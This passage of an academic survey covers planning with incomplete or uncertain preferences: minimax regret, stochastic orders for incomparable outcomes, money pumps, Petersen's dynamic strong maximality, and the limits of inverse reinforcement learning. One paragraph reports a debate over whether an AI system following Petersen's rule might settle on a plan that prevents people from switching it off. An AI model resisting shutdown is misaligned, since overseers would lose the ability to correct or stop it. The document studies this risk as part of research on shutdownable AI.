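The other objection is that minimax regret can depend on irrelevant alternatives. Suppose p1 sells out. None of the three rules would have chosen it, so its loss should arguably change nothing. But p2, which takes 6, is now the fastest plan. p7's largest regret falls from 8 to 6 while p5's stays at 7, so minimax regret switches from p5 to p7. A defender can answer that p1 was relevant because it showed how much time the traveller could have saved. That answer is coherent, but it leaves a planner that uses minimax regret open to manipulation. An airline could steer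 the planner away from a cheap fare by listing a very fast, very expensive flight that hardly anyone will book. Expected value and maximin don't have this weakness because they score each plan separately.

All three rules share a further problem, because they compare burdens across different possible preferences. Take again the traveller who would pay at most five units of cost to save one unit of time, and call the number she would pay k. The planner can write her burden as cost + k × time instead of w × time + (1 − w) × cost. With k = w/(1 − w), both formulas rank the plans identically for any one traveller. If the planner considers every k from 0 to 5 equally likely, the rules nevertheless choose differently:

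| Rule | Burden written with w | Burden written with k |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | p7 | p3 |
| Maximin | p7 | p1 |
| Minimax regret | p7 | p3 |

The formula with k gives more weight to the losses of impatient travellers, up to six times as much at k = 5. Minimax regret needs no prior, but somebody still has to decide how a loss under one possible preference compares with a loss under another. For a traveller who pays her own fares, measuring losses in money is easy to justify, and two of the three rules then give p3.

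## Planning when some outcomes cannot be ranked

Expected value, maximin and minimax regret are meant for a traveller who has a weight that the planner does not know. If she instead accepts every weight from 0.6 to 0.8, she cannot rank p3 and p7. A planner that respects her preferences can then only rule out plans that are worse for her and pick any of the rest. This is easy for a single choice among seven known plans. It is harder when chance affects the outcome, because the planner has to compare probabilities of outcomes that she cannot rank. It is also harder when the planner makes several choices in sequence, because choices that are each acceptable can together leave her worse off than necessary.

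### Goals that unfold in time

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, developed a planning method for the case where chance matters. Their example is a robot bee that pollinates the flowers in Bob's garden and has enough battery for 12 steps. Tulips have the shortest life, so Bob would like the robot to start with them. He distinguishes four outcomes:

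- **A:** tulips first, then at least one other type of flower
- **B:** two types of flower, starting with daisies or orchids
- **C:** only tulips
- **D:** only daisies, only orchids, or nothing

A is the best outcome and D the worst. Bob cannot rank B and C.

The outcome depends on the order of events, so the planner must track what the robot has done. It uses a finite automaton, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as events occur. Six states are enough for the garden: nothing pollinated yet, only tulips, only daisies, only orchids, tulips followed by something else, and two types starting with daisies or orchids. When the flight ends, the automaton's state shows which of the four outcomes Bob gets. A preference automaton adds a graph that ranks groups of states and may leave some groups unranked.

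In the 2022 version, the user had to supply this automaton. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) lets the user write each goal as a temporal logic formula and rank the formulas. Each formula has an automaton that recognises the histories satisfying it. The planner runs these automata side by side and groups the combined states that satisfy the same best goals.

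A history may satisfy several goals at once. The method then keeps only the best of them, and ranks one history at least as high as another if each of its best goals is at least as good as some best goal of the other. This works in the garden, where every flight has exactly one of the four outcomes, but it can go wrong when goals overlap. Suppose a tourist cannot rank seeing the castle and seeing the museum. If the tourist sees both in one day, both count as best goals. A day with only the castle ranks at least as high as this full day, because the castle is at least as good as itself. The full day does not rank at least as high as the castle-only day, because the museum is not at least as good as the castle. The planner would therefore favour the castle-only day, even though the tourist sees less. The tourist can prevent this by adding "castle and museum" as a separate goal, ranked above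 the other two.

### From ranked outcomes to ranked policies

Rain or a bird may interrupt the robot, so each policy leads to each outcome with some probability. Rahmani and colleagues illustrate the problem with three sets of probabilities, which could belong to three policies for the garden.

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Y | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
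| Z | 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% |

X is clearly the best. But Z has a fair chance of the best outcome and a large risk of the worst, while Y never achieves the best outcome and usually avoids the worst.

A stochastic order compares policies by their probabilities of ending in certain sets of outcomes. One policy ranks above another if its probability is at least as high for every set on a list, and higher for at least one. Rahmani and colleagues use three orders, which differ in the list:

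- The **strong** order uses every set that contains, along with any outcome, all the outcomes better than it. For Bob, these are {A}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}.
- The **weak** order uses one set for each outcome, containing everything at least as good as that outcome. This gives {A}, {A, B} and {A, C}.
- The **weak\*** order also uses one set for each outcome, containing everything that is better than it or that Bob cannot rank against it. This gives {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}.

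The full set of outcomes and the empty set make no difference, since their probabilities are always 100% and 0%.

| Ends in | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| A or B | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| A or C | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| A, B or C | 100% | 80% | 50% |

X ranks above Y and Z under all three orders. Y and Z differ only in the first and last rows. The weak order leaves out the last row, so it ranks Z above Y. The weak\* order leaves out the first row, so it ranks Y above Z. The strong order uses both rows and leaves the two policies unranked.

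If Bob could rank all four outcomes, the three orders would agree. Because he cannot, choosing an order means taking a view about risk that his ranking of outcomes does not determine. The strong order adds the least to what he has said. It ranks one policy above another only if the first has at least as high an expected utility under every utility function that fits his ranking, as in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues. It therefore leaves more policies unranked than the other two orders do, which is why Rahmani and colleagues call it conservative. A planner that uses the weak or weak\* order should first ask Bob whether reaching the best outcome or avoiding the worst matters more to him.

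### Turning the order into objectives

To find a good policy, the planner combines the MDP for the garden with the automaton. Each state of the combined MDP records where the robot is, what the bird and the weather are doing, and which state the automaton is in. The planner does not need a separate record of the robot's history, because the combined state contains everything from that history that matters to Bob.

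Maximising the probability of ending in each set on the order's list then becomes a separate objective, which gives a multi-objective MDP. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Rahmani and colleagues prove that no policy ranks above a Pareto-optimal one in the chosen stochastic order. The planner can therefore use existing software for multi-objective problems.

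Finding all the Pareto-optimal policies is usually infeasible. To find one, the planner can give each objective a weight, add up the weighted probabilities, and solve an ordinary MDP. Under the weak order, let the weights for {A}, {A, B} and {A, C} be v₁, v₂ and v₃, adding up to 1. A flight that ends in A counts towards all three objectives, so it is worth 1. B is worth v₂, C is worth v₃ and D is worth 0. These values form a complete utility function, so any choice of weights either ranks one of B and C above the other or makes them equally good, although Bob has said neither.

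Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each order and computed a policy from each set. No policy ranked above another from the same order. The table shows four of the policies for the weak order.

| Weights for {A}, {A, B}, {A, C} | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141, 0.541, 0.318 | 6.8% | 80.6% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.213, 0.395, 0.392 | 24.0% | 6.7% | 68.5% | 0.8% |
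| 0.428, 0.223, 0.349 | 23.9% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.742, 0.208, 0.050 | 24.0% | 19.2% | 54.7% | 2.1% |

Even a large weight on {A} does not raise the probability of A above about 24%. The robot needs all 12 steps to achieve A, so it fails if the bird makes it hide or if it is raining when it reaches the flowers.

In the second row, the weights for {A, B} and {A, C} are almost equal, but the robot still goes to the tulips most of the time. They are seven steps away, and it may still achieve A after pollinating them. If it starts with daisies or orchids, A is no longer possible. The chance of a better outcome therefore determines its choice between two outcomes that Bob cannot rank.

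That chance depends on how well the robot flies. In a second version of the problem, the robot reaches the cell it aims for only 70% of the time. With equal weights, the probability of A falls from 24.1% to 0.8%, and the robot now favours the other flowers. The probability of B rises from 5.3% to 82.1%, while that of C falls from 69.9% to 12.0%.

The method is practical for a problem of this size. The combined MDP has 36,649 states, and building it along with the garden's own MDP took about five seconds. Bob still has no reason to use one set of weights rather than another. The planner can show him several of the policies, or pick one and tell him that his preferences also allow others.

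### A dollar in one of two boxes

All three stochastic orders depend only on the probabilities of outcomes. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough when some outcomes are incomparable. In 2010, Caspar Hare described a case now known as opaque sweetening. Someone takes two prizes that you cannot rank, flips a coin to decide which prize goes in which of two closed boxes, and then adds a dollar to one box. You know which box has the dollar but not which prize is in it. The case raises the question of whether you must take the box with the dollar.

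Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, review the debate and argue that you must. In the traveller's version, one envelope contains a ticket for p3 and the other a ticket for p7, and whichever ticket is in the second envelope is half a unit cheaper.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain envelope | p3 at 15 | p7 at 5 |
| Discounted envelope | p7 at 4.5 | p3 at 14.5 |

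Both envelopes offer an even chance of each trip, but she pays less with the discounted one. The discounted envelope also has a lower expected burden at every weight she accepts. At w = 0.6, the expected burden is 9.5 for the discounted envelope and 9.7 for the plain one, and at w = 0.8 it is 9.5 and 9.6. The strong, weak and weak\* orders also rank the discounted envelope higher. But this agreement is not independent evidence, because all these methods assume that only the probabilities of outcomes matter, which is the point in dispute.

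The opposing argument is that she need not prefer the discounted envelope, because she already knows that she would not prefer it once she had seen inside both. If the coin lands heads, the choice is between p3 at 15 and p7 at 4.5, and she cannot rank them. If it lands tails, the choice is between p7 at 5 and p3 at 14.5, and she cannot rank those either.

In 2014, Miriam Schoenfield defended this conclusion by arguing that the purpose of choosing well is to end up with something better. The traveller is certain that the discounted envelope will not give her a better trip than the plain one, so this purpose does not support requiring her to take the discounted one, and she may take either. Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield defended a similar principle in the same year.

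Wlodek Rabinowicz pointed out that people should not always adopt the attitudes they know they would have with full information. Suppose the traveller can choose between two offers of p3, one with a discount if the coin lands heads and the other with the same discount if it lands tails. Before the toss, she should find the offers equally good, even though she knows she will prefer one of them afterwards. The argument for the plain envelope therefore needs a specific reason why she should adopt her fully informed attitude when that attitude is a lack of preference.

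Francis and Gustafsson do not find one. They consider, for example, whether she should defer only about preferences that settle what to choose. But if she can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, she knows that with full information she would prefer one of the bets to not betting. She should still refuse both bets if they are poor.

They also reply to Schoenfield's argument. A natural way to make it precise is to treat a state of the world as neutral if the person has no preference between the options' results in that state. This causes trouble with three gambles over three equally likely states.

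| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | p3 at 14.5 | p7 | p3 at 15 |
| G | p3 at 15 | p3 at 14.5 | p7 |
| H | p7 | p3 at 15 | p3 at 14.5 |

F is better than G in state 1, and she has no preference between their results in the other two states, so she should prefer F to G. By the same reasoning, she should prefer G to H because of state 2 and H to F because of state 3, which makes her preferences cyclic.

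Francis and Gustafsson propose instead comparing the respects in which trips are better or worse. With either envelope, the trip takes 9.5 units of time on average. The average cost is 10 with the plain envelope and 9.5 with the discounted one. Time therefore favours neither envelope, and cost favours the discounted one.

This approach implies that a person may prefer a gamble to another option without preferring any of the gamble's possible results to that option. For example, the earlier lottery between p7 and p3 is faster and cheaper on average than p5. A traveller who says only that she likes shorter and cheaper trips cannot rank p5 against p3 or p7, but she can reasonably prefer the lottery to p5 if each unit of time or cost matters equally to her. Francis and Gustafsson accept this and give a similar example with salary and holiday.

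Their other argument for the discounted envelope is more direct. We call two trips swappable if the traveller does not mind which she gets on heads and which on tails. Their assumption is that two trips are swappable whenever one is at least as good as the other in every respect she cares about. Suppose a bad trip, x, takes 13 and costs 16. It is slower and more expensive than both p3 and p7, so it is swappable with each of them. We can now compare four gambles over three equally likely states.

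| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p3 | p7 | x |
| 2 | x | p7 | p3 |
| 3 | p7 | x | p3 |
| 4 | p7 | p3 | x |

Each gamble after the first differs from the one above it only by a swap of x with p3 or p7. By the sure-thing principle, she can ignore the state in which a gamble and the one above it give the same result, so she finds each gamble as good as the one above. By transitivity, she finds gamble 4 as good as gamble 1. These two differ only in that p3 and p7 have changed places, so p3 and p7 must be swappable as well.

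She therefore finds the plain envelope as good as a reversed one with p7 on heads and p3 on tails, both at full price. The discounted envelope is better than the reversed one whichever way the coin lands, so by transitivity it is also better than the plain envelope.

A defender of the plain envelope has to reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the assumption about swapping. The swapping assumption is the most open to attack because, as Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge, it resembles what they want to prove. But it covers only trips that she can rank in every respect, and rejecting it even for those trips would leave little room for reasoning with probabilities.

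A planner can act without settling the dispute, because both sides allow choosing the discounted envelope. If the traveller faces the same choice every week, always taking the discount gives her the same mix of trips in the long run and saves her half a unit each time.

### Losing by swapping

A person with incomplete preferences can also lose through a series of choices. Suppose the traveller holds a ticket for p3 at 14.5. The planner offers to exchange it for p7, and she agrees because she cannot rank the two. The planner then offers to exchange p7 for p3 at 15, and she agrees again because she cannot rank these either. She now has her original trip but has paid half a unit more for it.

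Economists call such a sequence a money pump. This one is not forcing, because her preferences allowed each exchange but did not require it. *Why Not Subagents?* points out that the planner cannot solve the problem by recording "no preference" as equal utility. Both p3 at 14.5 and p3 at 15 would then have the same utility as p7, and therefore as each other, so the planner's records would not reflect the half-unit difference.

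One simple remedy is to refuse any exchange unless the new option is better. The traveller then keeps p3 at 14.5 and loses nothing. But suppose she starts with p3 at 15, can exchange it for p7, and can then exchange p7 for p3 at 14.5. Under this rule, she refuses the first exchange and misses the cheaper ticket.

She can also prevent the loss by remembering the options she has turned down and never accepting anything worse than one of them. After giving up p3 at 14.5, she can keep p7 but cannot take p3 at 15. This rule does not guarantee the gain in the other sequence, because she might still keep p3 at 15 if she does not look ahead to the second exchange.

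If she does look ahead, she can compare complete plans. In the sequence that led to a loss, the possible results are p3 at 14.5, p7, and p3 at 15. She rules out p3 at 15 because it is worse than p3 at 14.5. In the sequence with the cheaper ticket, she rules out keeping p3 at 15 because two exchanges would get her p3 at 14.5. But if she replans after each step, she also needs memory, because once she holds p7, p3 at 14.5 is no longer available and none of her remaining options rules out p3 at 15.

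### Dynamic strong maximality

Petersen (2023) combines foresight and memory in one rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The rule builds on strong maximality, which Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* for choosing from a set of options. Under strong maximality, a person first eliminates every option that is worse than another. She then eliminates any remaining option that she considers exactly as good as one she has eliminated. If her preferences are transitive, the second step removes nothing new, because an option as good as an eliminated one is also worse than some other option.

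The second step matters because Bradley holds that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, only Suzumura consistent. Suzumura consistency means that a chain of options, each at least as good as the next, can lead back to its starting point only if no step is a strict preference. Bradley shows that this condition is necessary and sufficient for strong maximality to always leave at least one option to choose.

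Petersen's dynamic strong maximality applies the rule to plans. At each point, the person takes the acceptable plans among those still open to her, removes any that was worse than another plan at an earlier point, and picks freely from the rest. When she holds p7, the removal step rules out exchanging it for p3 at 15. The rule never makes her choose against her preferences, because it only selects among plans she already finds acceptable.

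Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. He proves results for different ways of planning ahead:

- A **naive** agent makes a new plan at every step without predicting its own later choices. With dynamic strong maximality and no uncertainty, it can reach every acceptable end result and no others. The result extends to uncertainty if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
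- A **sophisticated** agent works backwards from the end and predicts its later choices. Ordinary strong maximality does not always protect it, but the dynamic version does. This holds under uncertainty even when the probability of an event depends on the agent's later plans.
- A **resolute** agent makes one plan at the start and follows it even if it would later prefer something else. It is invulnerable by construction.

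When there is no uncertainty, an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences is safe from forcing money pumps even if it never looks ahead. It can still lose through exchanges that it was free to refuse.

These results answer the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to avoidable losses, but they do not make the choice easier for a planner that serves a person. The traveller's planner needs information about which exchanges may come later and a record of the offers she has turned down. With both, it can warn her that she gave up the same trip at a lower price.

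### Acting as if the preference were complete

If the traveller avoids loss by letting her earlier choices restrict later ones, she may end up acting as if she had a complete preference. Petersen calls this trammelling.

For example, suppose the traveller makes two journeys, can take any of the seven plans on each, and cares about total time and total cost. On a single journey, she finds p1, p3 and p7 all acceptable. But taking p1 on one journey and p7 on the other takes 16 and costs 30, while taking p3 on both takes 14 and costs the same. So if she plans ahead and takes p1 on the first journey, she won't take p7 on the second. However many journeys she knows about in advance, an acceptable combination of these three plans never contains both p1 and p7, so there is always some weight at which a traveller with a complete preference could have chosen the same combination.

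In a part of the post written with Eric Chen, Petersen replies that this confuses what an agent chooses with what it must choose. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay and water may set off towards either. Once it is walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose the water. Similarly, the traveller could have started with p7, and the acceptable combinations were the same before and after her first choice.

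The AI researcher John Wentworth objects that this only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start. On his reading, the agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If what matters is how the agent behaves, it helps little that the agent could have picked another plan.

The dispute matters to Wentworth and Petersen because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a way to design AI systems that let people switch them off. Such a system has no preference between outcomes in which people switch it off at different times, so it has no reason to interfere with the switch. Wentworth fears that a system following Petersen's rule could settle on a plan that prevents shutdown. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans is not enough to ensure that a system lets people switch it off, and says that other parts of Thornley's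 proposal must determine how it chooses among them. He also notes that a system with a real gap in its preferences may choose differently when it faces the same options again.

Petersen shows that the agent's preferences stay incomplete, and Wentworth is right about how the agent acts once it has settled on a plan. For a traveller choosing between p3 and p7, acting consistently after a free choice is harmless and even useful. For a system that might resist shutdown, how it acts matters most.

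The agent may discover options that it had not considered. Petersen finds that its freedom of choice remains intact if the new options lead only to outcomes it already knew about, but new outcomes can restrict that freedom. Suppose the traveller thinks that her choice between p3 at 14.5 and p7 is final, and takes p7. She then learns that she can exchange it for p3 at 15. She cannot rank p7 against p3 at 15, but she has to refuse the exchange to avoid ending up with something worse than p3 at 14.5, which she gave up.

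For transitive preferences and choices without chance events, Petersen proves limits on how much an agent's earlier choices can restrict its later ones. The agent remains free to choose among options it cannot rank, as long as none of them is worse than any other option it could ever face. He also divides the options into classes, so that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent can always choose freely among the best options of the different classes, however many choices it has already made. With five classes, for instance, this leaves at least five options to choose from freely.

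The result about classes does not apply to the traveller, because her options do not divide into such classes. She can rank p3 at 15 against p3 at 12, and p3 at 12 against p7, but not p3 at 15 against p7. The same problem arises whenever a large enough discount can settle a hard choice. Petersen's classes suit someone who would not trade one kind of good for any amount of another, which is probably rare among travellers.

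Trammelling also makes choices harder to interpret. The traveller keeps p7 and refuses p3 at 15 because she had already turned down the same trip at 14.5. An observer who doesn't know what she was offered before can't discover this, and might conclude from her choice that her weight is at most 2/3.

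## Inferring preferences from what people do

Suppose the planner sees the traveller buy p3 when p7 was also on sale. To learn anything about her weight w from this, the planner needs a human model, which is a set of assumptions about how her preferences and beliefs lead to her choices. Her purchase shows that w is at least 2/3 if she always takes the better plan, but it shows nothing about w if she buys tickets at random.

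Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000. Early methods looked for a reward function under which the person's behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this approach works poorly on real data because people sometimes choose badly and care about things the model leaves out.

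### A model of noisy choice

The usual way to allow for mistakes is the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person picks option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the value of c to her, the sum runs over all her options, and β is a consistency parameter. With β = 0, she picks at random. As β grows, she picks the best option more and more reliably. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula for a person whose choices come within a given distance of the best one on average. Among all the distributions that fit this description, it has the highest entropy, so it assumes the least beyond it.

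Between two plans, only the difference in value matters. The burden of p3 is 15w − 10 lower than that of p7, so the traveller picks p3 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β · (15w − 10)))

The planner then updates its beliefs about w by Bayes' rule:

P(w | choice) = P(choice | w) · P(w) / Σ P(choice | w′) · P(w′)

Suppose w is either 0.5 or 0.8, and the planner considers both equally likely. With β = 1, the traveller picks p3 88.1% of the time if w is 0.8 and 7.6% of the time if w is 0.5. If she picks p3, the probability that w is 0.8 rises to 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.076), or about 0.92. This probability would be different under another model of how she chooses.

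| Human model | Picks p3 if w = 0.5 | Picks p3 if w = 0.8 | Probability of w = 0.8 after she picks p3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, fairly consistent | 7.6% | 88.1% | 0.92 |
| β = 0.1, very inconsistent | 43.8% | 55.0% | 0.56 |
| β = −1, usually picks the worse plan | 92.4% | 11.9% | 0.11 |

If she picks p3 three times, the model with β = 1 puts the probability of w = 0.8 above 99.9%. That confidence is justified if her mistakes are independent. But if she has never noticed that p7 exists, the three purchases repeat a single mistake, and the planner's near certainty is unjustified. Inconsistent choices aren't always mistakes either, because a traveller who cannot rank the two plans but has to pick one will also choose inconsistently.

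### Comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and instructions

Jeon and colleagues show that the noisy-choice model covers many kinds of behaviour. The planner has to specify the options the person was choosing from and the plan, or mixture of plans, that each option stands for. The table applies this to the traveller. Its last column assumes that she makes no mistakes.

| Behaviour | Options she chose from | What each option stands for | Conclusion about w |
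|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: picks p3 over p7 | p3 and p7 | the plan itself | at least 2/3 |
| Demonstration: books p3 herself | all seven plans | the plan itself | between 2/3 and 10/13 |
| Correction: changes the travel time of a proposed p7 from 12 to 7 | every travel time on offer | the plan with that time | between 2/3 and 10/13 |
| Instruction: says "in at most 8" when she could have said "for at most 15" | the two instructions | an average of the plans that fit | at least 12/17, or about 0.71 |

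Four plans meet the first instruction by taking at most 8 units of time, and they average 6.25 units of time and 20.5 units of cost. The four plans that cost at most 15 average 10 units of time and 11.5 units of cost. The first instruction therefore saves 3.75 units of time for 9 more units of cost, which is worthwhile if w is at least 12/17. This reading is crude because the averaging includes p4, which a sensible planner would never book.

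The same approach works for behaviour that people do not intend as information. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it continue. Shoes in a neat row by the door suggest that somebody wanted them that way. Even a badly written reward function is evidence of what its author wanted.

The planner can easily be wrong about what the options were. Suppose p1 had sold out when the traveller booked p3. If the planner assumes p1 was available, it will infer that w is at most 10/13, but with p1 sold out, anyone with w up to 7/8 would have booked p3. If her w is 0.85, the planner will keep booking p3 for her even after p1 becomes available again, though she would prefer p1. Rachel Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that such errors can be catastrophic for the inference.

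The planner may also lack information that the person had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) points out that a doctor's good decision can look like a mistake if the medical record omits something the doctor saw. The paper's method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. A large change suggests that information is missing, though the decisions may instead have been poor.

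### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Even with the right human model and unlimited data, behaviour does not fully determine a reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses which changes to a reward function leave the data unchanged. The ambiguity is harmless if those changes also leave the planner's decision unchanged.

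One such change is potential shaping, which replaces R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives each state a number. If Φ is 3 for a hub airport and 0 elsewhere, the traveller gains 3γ on arriving at the hub and loses 3 on leaving it one step later. With discounting, the two cancel exactly, so her behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the same limit for noisy choices and links it to older results in econometrics.

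Another change moves reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average fixed. Suppose a train is on time half the time. One traveller values it at 6 when it is on time and 2 when it is late, and another values it at 4 either way. Both value the train at 4 on average, so both take a bus worth 5. If the train starts running on time nine times out of ten, it is worth 5.6 to the first traveller, who should switch, but still 4 to the second.

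Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this holds generally for the standard human models. The ambiguity does no harm as long as the planner stays in the environment where it learned the reward function. In a new environment, the learned reward function is not guaranteed to lead to good decisions. This is a serious limit, because a planner that stayed in the original environment could just copy what the person did before. More varied evidence helps. If the planner has also watched the traveller on a line where trains are usually punctual, it can tell the two preferences apart.

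### Preferences or irrationality

So far, the planner has known how the traveller's preferences lead to her choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who has to infer this too. It models a person as a reward function and a decision procedure, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. The observer knows her behaviour perfectly and looks for a pair that produces it.

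Any reward function fits, because there is always a decision procedure that ignores it and does whatever she does. If the traveller always books p3, then perhaps:

- she has a weight of 0.7 and chooses well;
- she wants nothing, and books p3 mechanically;
- she values each act of booking p3 for its own sake;
- she wants trips to be slow and expensive, and always picks the one she likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, which normally rules out absurd ones, does not help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that produces her behaviour must contain enough information to do so, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The second and third explanations add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The fourth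 is the first with two signs reversed, which adds only a few symbols.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that a realistic explanation is much more complex because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument about the fourth explanation does not depend on this conjecture. However complex the true explanation is, its reverse is about as complex, so simplicity cannot show whether the traveller likes or dislikes short, cheap trips.

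More observations would not solve the problem, because the argument already assumes perfect knowledge of her behaviour. Her beliefs are also hard to infer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much of an agent's model of the world remains uncertain after observing its behaviour, and what the agent might therefore do when circumstances change.

### When the human model is wrong

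Any model of human behaviour that a planner adopts will be partly wrong in practice. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors are harmless for three common models. One of these, maximum causal entropy, describes a person who values randomness in her own behaviour as well as reward. She might take a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with tight connections, because the direct train leaves more room for mistakes.

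| Human model | Harmless errors if the planner needs the right ranking of all policies | Harmless errors if it needs only the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | none | none |
| Noisy choice | a wrong β | any, if she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | a wrong weight on randomness | no simple description |

A wrong β is harmless because the planner can make up for it by rescaling the rewards. Suppose the traveller has w = 0.8 and β = 0.5, and the planner assumes β = 1. She picks p3 over p7 73% of the time and p1 over p3 55% of the time. The planner can fit both figures with weights of 0.4 on time and 0.1 on cost. These are half her real weights, but their ratio is right, so the planner correctly chooses p1.

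However, the planner must be able to rescale the weights, and the burden formula prevents this by requiring the two weights to add up to 1. A planner that uses the formula and sees only the choices between p3 and p7 infers w = 0.73 and wrongly books p3. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the corresponding condition in its analysis, where a wrong β amounts to a rescaled reward as long as the rescaled reward is among those the learner considers.

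None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the effects of actions. Suppose the traveller declines to make a single payment of 10 for a quiet seat on every future trip. If the planner assumes a discount factor of 0.99, it values those seats at 100 times the value of one and concludes that a quiet seat is worth less than 0.1 to her. If her discount factor is really 0.95, the seats are worth only 20 times the value of one, and a quiet seat may be worth up to 0.5 to her. The planner could then refuse a quiet seat for 0.3 that she would gladly buy.

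The 2022 results require exactly the right ranking or the right best policies, so they treat small and large errors alike. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the size of the error. Ordinary distance between reward functions is misleading here, because the weights 0.8 and 0.2 rank plans exactly as 0.4 and 0.1 do, while two tiny reward functions can be very close and rank everything in opposite ways. The paper's measure first removes differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, and it is zero only when the rankings agree. By this measure, very mild errors in the model of the human can still cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

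Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They prove that in problems with continuous actions, for any data set and any human model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose preferences the planner gets badly wrong. But the proof requires her to differ from the model at precisely the actions in the data, and they consider such a person unlikely in practice.

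They then assume that the probabilities of actions respond to the reward parameters in a well-behaved way, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises cannot become more likely again as it rises further. In that case,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · average error in the human model

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds, and the error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A better human model then guarantees a smaller bound on the error.

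Hong and colleagues tested this on grid mazes, where simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future, and on a game of landing a spacecraft. They also recorded ten people playing the game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human behaviour. As they moved the human model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

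The two groups' results are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask what can go wrong for any reward function, while Hong and colleagues test natural biases in tasks with one unknown number, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data pick out a single reward function, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Their bound also guarantees almost nothing when people plan far ahead. For two actions and rewards of at most 1, it limits the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor to 0.7 if the factors are 0.50 and 0.54, but to 320 if they are 0.95 and 0.99.

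The planner may not detect that its model of behaviour is wrong. A wrong model still yields a well-defined reward function, though not necessarily the person's own (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, 2025). In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (*Human irrationality*, 2021) found that assuming noisy choice for a person with a different bias did far more damage than the bias itself. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a larger one further away. A planner that assumes noisy choice infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to her as the larger one. A planner that models the bias correctly can sometimes learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

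### Adding assumptions and evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to their result by adding "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. A planner could assume, for example, that nobody wants a trip to be slow and expensive for its own sake. This rules out the reversed preference but does not show whether the traveller books p3 by choice or out of habit.

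Another reply is to combine several kinds of evidence. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note that demonstrations and comparisons can each remove ambiguity that the other leaves. The traveller could also tell the planner that she booked p3 in a hurry and never looked at the price. But the planner needs a human model to interpret this statement too, and the model has to allow for her misremembering. Extra evidence helps most when her mistakes in one kind of behaviour are unlikely to recur in another.

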